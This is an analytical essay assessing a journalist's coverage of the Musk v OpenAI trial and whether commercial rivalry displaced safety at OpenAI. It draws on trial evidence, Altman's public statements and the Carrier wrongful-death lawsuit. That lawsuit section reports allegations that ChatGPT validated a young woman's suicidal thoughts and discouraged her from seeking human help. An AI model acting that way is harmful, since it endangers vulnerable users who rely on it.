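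The jury couldn't have awarded any of it, because Gonzalez Rogers had split the trial in two and kept the question of remedies for herself. Wazzan had been testifying about remedies for an hour when the clerk interrupted to announce a verdict.

Even on the first part, the jury only advised the judge, who made the legal decision. She immediately adopted its finding, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, and dismissed the claims aloud, with a written ruling to follow. She added that she had always said she would accept the jury's verdict, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Thinking the jurors had decided the case would therefore have made little practical difference to Montgomery's readers, though the distinction matters more on appeal.

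### The appeal

Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and Molo confirmed the plan. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Musk called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury "as a fig leaf". He is partly right, because the decision was formally hers. But she had twice declined to dismiss the case on exactly this ground, which would be odd if she were hostile to him.

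The Decoder (2026) ran a headline saying that Musk "appeals", but the story reported only that he had announced he would appeal. As of early December 2026, press and legal coverage shows no sign of a notice of appeal, a brief or a ruling from the Ninth Circuit. It is too early to say that he has dropped the appeal, because a notice could have gone unreported and motions in the trial court can delay the deadline for filing one.

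If Musk does appeal, his chances look poor. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, said that appeals on this sort of finding are very rare because the rule is usually clear. Appeal judges mostly leave findings of fact alone, and the date by which Musk should have known what OpenAI was doing is largely a question of fact. Musk would probably need to show that the court applied the wrong legal test for when the limitation period began. If he succeeded, he would most likely get another hearing, and the court would still have to decide whether OpenAI broke faith with its donors.

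## Does Montgomery show that money and rivalry displaced safety at OpenAI?

The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, so the court did not rule on whether OpenAI had put profit ahead of its mission. In TechScape, Montgomery has been much more willing to say that it did. There is a lot of evidence for this view, but it shows more clearly that money and rivalry mattered at OpenAI than that they displaced safety. Showing that they displaced safety requires a decision that OpenAI would have made differently without those pressures.

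### The newsletter of 28 April

The day after jury selection began, Montgomery wrote in *The personal pettiness of the Elon Musk v OpenAI trial* that the case "could have been a major moment for AI safety". A court was about to examine a promise to develop AI for everyone's benefit, and it might have had to consider what the technology should be for. Montgomery did not expect that to happen, because the fight was "motivated by money and personal grievance".

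The argument runs roughly as follows. Musk presented himself as the defender of safe AI, but he owns xAI, a competitor of OpenAI that makes the chatbot Grok, and its record makes him a poor advocate for caution. If he won, he would damage a rival, and if Altman won, OpenAI could get on with selling shares. Commercial interests would benefit either way, so the public would learn little. (The newsletter also calls the suit one for breach of contract, the same slip as in the May analysis.)

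Montgomery's account of Musk is well supported. An earlier TechScape noted that Grok had "declared itself a Nazi" in 2025. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) says that Musk tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial, and that this called his reputation as an AI saviour into question.

A plaintiff with bad motives can still have a good case, and the outcome of this one mattered to the public. Undoing the conversion would have helped xAI, but it might also have given the nonprofit more power over the laboratory.

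The last step, from selfish motives to an uninformed public, is the weakest. Lawyers can demand the other side's internal documents whatever their client's reasons for suing, and a very rich plaintiff with a grudge has a strong incentive to keep demanding them. The personal grievance Montgomery complained about was probably a large part of why so much became public.

### Brockman's diary

The best example is a source Montgomery used in the argument, the private notes Greg Brockman kept during the founders' 2017 dispute.

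In September of that year Brockman called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself how he could become worth $1 billion. He thought a deal on Musk's terms would "nuke" both the others' freedom to decide for themselves and the financial rewards. Fortune (2026) called the notes the most damaging single piece of evidence for Musk's claim that OpenAI had deceived him. That claim mattered legally because a donor can get around the usual obstacles to suing over a gift by proving that the charity lied when he gave the money.

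The entries from November are worse for OpenAI. At a meeting on 6 November, Brockman and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. Brockman then wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit" if their position was going to be different three months later. Public Notice's *Musk aims to kneecap OpenAI with Altman trollsuit*, which is critical of Musk, quotes two more lines. Brockman admits that "the true answer is that we want Elon out" and writes that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and convert it without him.

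These notes support Montgomery on money and rivalry. A co-founder of a charity was wondering how to become a billionaire, and he seems to have been at least as worried about Musk's control as about the money. The notes also show that he knew what would be wrong, though people don't usually quote them to show that.

These lines don't show much about safety. In 2017 OpenAI was a research laboratory five years away from releasing ChatGPT, and none of the lines concerns a risky product or a test that somebody wanted to skip. A person can want a billion dollars and also want to build AI carefully. Judging whether money took priority over care requires looking at what OpenAI did later.

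Gonzalez Rogers had quoted the diary in the January order that sent the case to trial. So when Montgomery predicted that the public would learn little, the lawsuit had already exposed one of the most revealing documents in OpenAI's history, which Montgomery was using.

### Did the public learn little?

The trial produced more evidence, most importantly the testimony of Murati, Toner and Sutskever about Altman's candour. One exhibit, an email that Altman sent to the board on 1 October 2022, got less attention but bears more directly on rivalry.

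Altman told the directors that he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 (OpenAI's main model from 2020) that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it soon, "before Stability [a rival AI company] or someone else does". He said the release would help discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". Willison (2026) published the passage in July.

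One could defend the first reason on safety grounds, since fewer companies giving away powerful models might mean less misuse. The second is plainly about keeping money from competitors. An outsider who saw OpenAI give away a model would probably have taken it for generosity or a return to the founders' original openness. The email is better evidence than the diary for Montgomery's view of the company, because it concerns a business decision and Altman wrote it to the people who were supposed to supervise him.

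The prediction was more accurate on the larger question. The trial didn't clarify what AI should be for or which safety tests a company should have to pass before releasing a model. People mostly learned about the character of those involved. After two weeks of testimony, Max Chafkin wrote in Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. OpenAI Leaves Both Sides Bruised* (2026) that the trial had become a public test of the industry's credibility, and that both sides appeared to be surrendering the "moral high ground".

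Montgomery seems to have reached a similar conclusion. The 18 May analysis describes the industry as ruled by a "small cabal", and the 19 May newsletter was headlined "What did we learn from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's courtroom drama?" The "cabal" remark is hard to reconcile with April's forecast, because if a handful of people control a technology this important, and a month of evidence showed how they treat one another, the public learned something worth knowing.

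"Cabal" is the wrong word for them, though, because it suggests people who conspire together, and these people were suing each other. Sarah Kreps of Cornell, whom Montgomery also quoted, more accurately described "a remarkably small group of powerful tech figures" in The Philadelphia Inquirer, whose feuds with one another still help to decide where AI goes. The choice of word affects the remedy. The obvious answer to a conspiracy is to break it up or replace the conspirators, but neither would do much to stop rivals from cutting corners for fear of losing to each other.

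In August 2026 Altman expressed much the same worry, that control of AI could end up in too few hands (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). TechRadar used his words as its headline, *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future*. He may well mean it, but in 2022 he was explaining to his board how to make it harder for newcomers to raise money, and fewer newcomers would leave the market in fewer hands.

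### "Corporate DNA"

Montgomery had made a more direct case about safety six months before the trial. *OpenAI throws caution to the wind* (Montgomery, 2025), published on 6 October 2025, compared two new AI video apps, OpenAI's Sora and Meta's Vibes. Both offered an endless feed of clips, but Sora let people make videos of themselves and their friends and had fewer guardrails. Montgomery thought this freedom was "a big reason" Sora was more popular, and linked to a Guardian report on violent and racist videos in the app.

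Montgomery then generalised in the newsletter: "Throwing caution to the wind is part of OpenAI's corporate DNA." The example was ChatGPT. Google's researchers had written the paper behind OpenAI's product, and Google had equally powerful chatbots in 2022. It held them back for fear of damaging its reputation, whereas OpenAI had no reputation to lose. Montgomery also quoted Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, in which the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf calls OpenAI's red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave before release) "patchy and ad hoc".

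This argument is better than the one about pettiness because it includes a mechanism. An upstart gains more from an early release than an established company does and loses less if the release goes badly, so it takes more risks, whoever is in charge. The argument fits Toner's evidence that the old board wasn't told about ChatGPT's release.

The evidence about Sora is thinner. In the same passage, Montgomery gives another reason for the app's success: videos of people you know are more interesting than videos of nobody. One launch isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart. The newsletter's evidence about Grok is that it has 20 times as many App Store reviews as Meta AI. That is a shaky measure, since many people use Meta's assistant inside WhatsApp or Instagram and never download the separate app.

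The word "DNA" is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the reasoning. If OpenAI was reckless in 2022 because it had nothing to lose, it should have become more careful by 2025, when it had hundreds of millions of users to lose. Either OpenAI ignored this change in incentives, or competition was creating a new incentive to take risks. Montgomery doesn't choose between these explanations, but the second seems more likely.

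### What Altman said and what followed

Altman's public statements offer a fairer test than Sora, because they let readers compare OpenAI with its own chief executive's standards.

| Date | Altman's statement | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Combining ads with AI was "uniquely unsettling", and ads would be a last resort | OpenAI announced tests of ads in ChatGPT on 16 January 2026 |
| August 2025 | OpenAI had been tempted to add sexual content and had resisted | Altman announced erotica for ChatGPT in October 2025; OpenAI delayed it in March 2026 |
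| October 2025 | OpenAI had mitigated ChatGPT's serious mental health issues and could relax its restrictions | Families went on suing over harm to users |
| February 2026 | The US military would not use OpenAI's product for autonomous killing or mass surveillance | In March, Altman admitted that OpenAI can't control how the Pentagon uses it |

Money clearly drove the change on ads. Olson (2026) noted in *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook* that OpenAI had burned through about $8 billion in 2025. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) cited internal documents projecting a $14 billion loss by the end of 2026. Altman broke no promise, since calling ads a last resort meant OpenAI could use them if it got desperate, and the company said it would label the ads and keep them apart from ChatGPT's answers. Ads aren't mainly a safety matter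 unless they influence what the chatbot tells people.

The reversal on erotica is more telling because Altman had explained the temptation himself. In August 2025 he told the podcaster Cleo Abram that a "sex bot avatar" would "juice growth", and he cited OpenAI's refusal to add one as a sign of restraint. 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality* juxtaposed that interview with the announcement of erotica two months later. *OpenAI Plans to Add Erotica to ChatGPT* (Romero, 2025) reproduced Altman's post, which justified the change by saying that "we have been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues". He gave no figures in the passage to support this. OpenAI postponed the "adult mode" in March to focus on higher-priority work.

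The Pentagon deal is the clearest example of rivalry. According to headlines on the Guardian's topic page *Sam Altman*, OpenAI agreed to work with the US military after Donald Trump dropped Anthropic over that company's ethical concerns. OpenAI benefited from its rival's scruples, and the assurance that came with its contract lasted only a few weeks. The page doesn't list bylines, so Montgomery's colleagues may have written the reports.

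### The race to sell shares

From late May, Montgomery continued this theme in his coverage of the companies' plans to go public. One newsletter described Musk and Altman's rivalry as reaching "boiling point" as the IPO race intensified. In the same week as the verdict, Musk's rocket company SpaceX, by then also an AI competitor, had disclosed its plan to list on the Nasdaq, and Semafor wrote that OpenAI was threatening to draw attention away from SpaceX.

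The cost of computing probably explains more than the feud does. The Week's *Who will win the AI IPO race between SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI?* quoted the Financial Times on three companies trying to "command the deepest pool of capital". In that account, old grudges had only "sharpened" the contest. With bills this large, the companies would compete for the same investors even if their chief executives got along.

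OpenAI didn't seem to be racing to beat Musk to the market when it made the filing that Montgomery reported on. On 8 June the company said it had confidentially submitted draft paperwork, which lets regulators review a planned share sale before the public sees the accounts. It announced this itself because it expected a leak, according to The Paypers. It had not settled on a date and said some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026).

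The newsletter headlined "Anthropic surges as OpenAI struggles to keep up" has held up well. Anthropic outsold OpenAI for the first time in the second quarter, with $11.6 billion in sales against about $6.7 billion, according to Tech Brew's *The frontier race upset*. OpenAI then recovered somewhat. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, cited Financial Times figures from August showing that OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen 35% so far that quarter, to more than $40 billion, after it launched GPT-5.6. Anthropic's was $65 billion in July. Anthropic also went public first, on 19 November, according to the Associated Press.

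Montgomery has also compared Anthropic's talk of safety with its commercial aims. The comparison is some of the more useful material in the newsletters because he doesn't treat the problem as peculiar to Altman. Anthropic's dispute with Trump suggests that its principles can cost it business. But Tech Brew wrote in August that Anthropic and OpenAI had swapped places on safety as well as revenue, joking that the one "printing money" was also the one refusing to slow down. If a company's caution shrinks as its sales grow, its reputation for caution is a weak safeguard, though one summer is too short to establish that pattern.

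### The Carrier lawsuit

Most of this concerns what executives wanted. The lawsuit that Montgomery reported in June is about what a product allegedly did to somebody.

Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old developer in Montréal, died by suicide in July 2025. Her mother, Kristie Carrier, sued OpenAI in California on 11 June 2026 for product liability, wrongful death and negligence, among other claims. BetaKit's *OpenAI sued by mother of Montréal woman who died by suicide* reported that, according to the filing, Alice had confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT. Kristie Carrier alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o, the model Alice used, to be addictive and left out necessary safeguards. insauga's *Canadian woman sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT led to daughter’s death* (2026) reported that she also alleges the chatbot validated Alice's suicidal thoughts and discouraged her from seeking human help.

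If a court accepted the claim about design, that would come closer than anything in Musk's case to showing that money displaced safety. It would mean OpenAI made its product harder to put down because it earned more that way, and left out protections it knew people needed. These are still allegations, and the family's lawyers would have to prove what OpenAI's designers intended as well as what the chatbot wrote.

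The case shows how serious the problems were that Altman said OpenAI had mitigated, and why his word alone wasn't enough. It doesn't show that his October 2025 statement was false, because Alice Carrier died three months before he made it. Other families have sued on different grounds, including the family of a victim of the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada, who alleged in March 2026 that OpenAI could have prevented the attack.

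### Altman's defence

Altman answers the charge of greed by saying that only a for-profit structure could raise the money the work requires. OpenAI's finances support his argument. The company raised $122 billion in March 2026, more than 3,000 times what Musk gave, and The Paypers reported that it expects to spend about as much as it raised on computing power for research alone by 2028. It projects burning $85 billion that year even if its sales double. A nonprofit that refused investment would probably have become a minor laboratory with good principles but no influence over how others built AI.

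This justifies having a commercial arm, but it doesn't by itself justify removing the limits on investors' returns or releasing a product before the safety work is finished. OpenAI needs so much money because it has chosen to stay at the front of the race, and its charter described circumstances in which it would stop competing. Altman could reply that investors at this scale wouldn't have accepted a cap. That is plausible, but it would mean the investors are setting the terms, which is more or less Montgomery's complaint.

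In the autumn of 2026, Altman argued in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. Three weeks later, as AI companies signed up to a voluntary safety pact with the Trump administration, he said the world should accept some "bad things" happening with AI, according to a headline on Fortune's *Sam Altman* page. The two statements are compatible, since someone can tolerate small harms and still stop to prevent a catastrophic one, but a voluntary pact leaves Altman with a large say in which harms count as small.

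OpenAI's IPO was also behind schedule by then. In June the company gave convenience as its reason, and it had just had a poor half-year for sales, so the delay is not good evidence for Altman that safety won over money. Staying private also leaves everyone else knowing less about OpenAI, because a listed company has to publish its accounts and describe its risks to investors.

### Are the personalities a distraction?

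The journalist Kate Aronoff objects to this style of coverage, arguing that attention to chief executives' characters distracts from regulation. Karen Hao made a related point in the Guardian. She found Brockman's diary and Murati's testimony revealing, but wrote that if OpenAI lost its lead, "another barely distinguishable competitor" would take its place, and she included Anthropic among the candidates.

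The objection applies to much of TechScape. The April newsletter complained that a trial about AI safety had shrunk to a personal quarrel, but then focused on the quarrel itself. "Boiling point" is the language of a feud. Montgomery could defend this approach with a line about Musk from the October 2025 issue: "The more influential someone is, the more journalists must pay attention to them." Influence is a good reason to report what powerful people do, but a weaker reason to explain an industry by their temperaments.

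It applies much less to the rest of the work. The passage on Google's caution and OpenAI's lack of it is about incentives and would hold under another chief executive. The report on the Carrier family concerns product liability, one of the ways the law regulates companies. BetaKit noted that the suit came as Canada introduced a bill to make chatbot providers liable for harm.

Aronoff's point about distraction from regulation would also be stronger if there were more regulation. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 depended on him to tell them what OpenAI was doing, and the October 2026 pact is voluntary. Readers need to know whether a chief executive keeps his word when it is the main safeguard.
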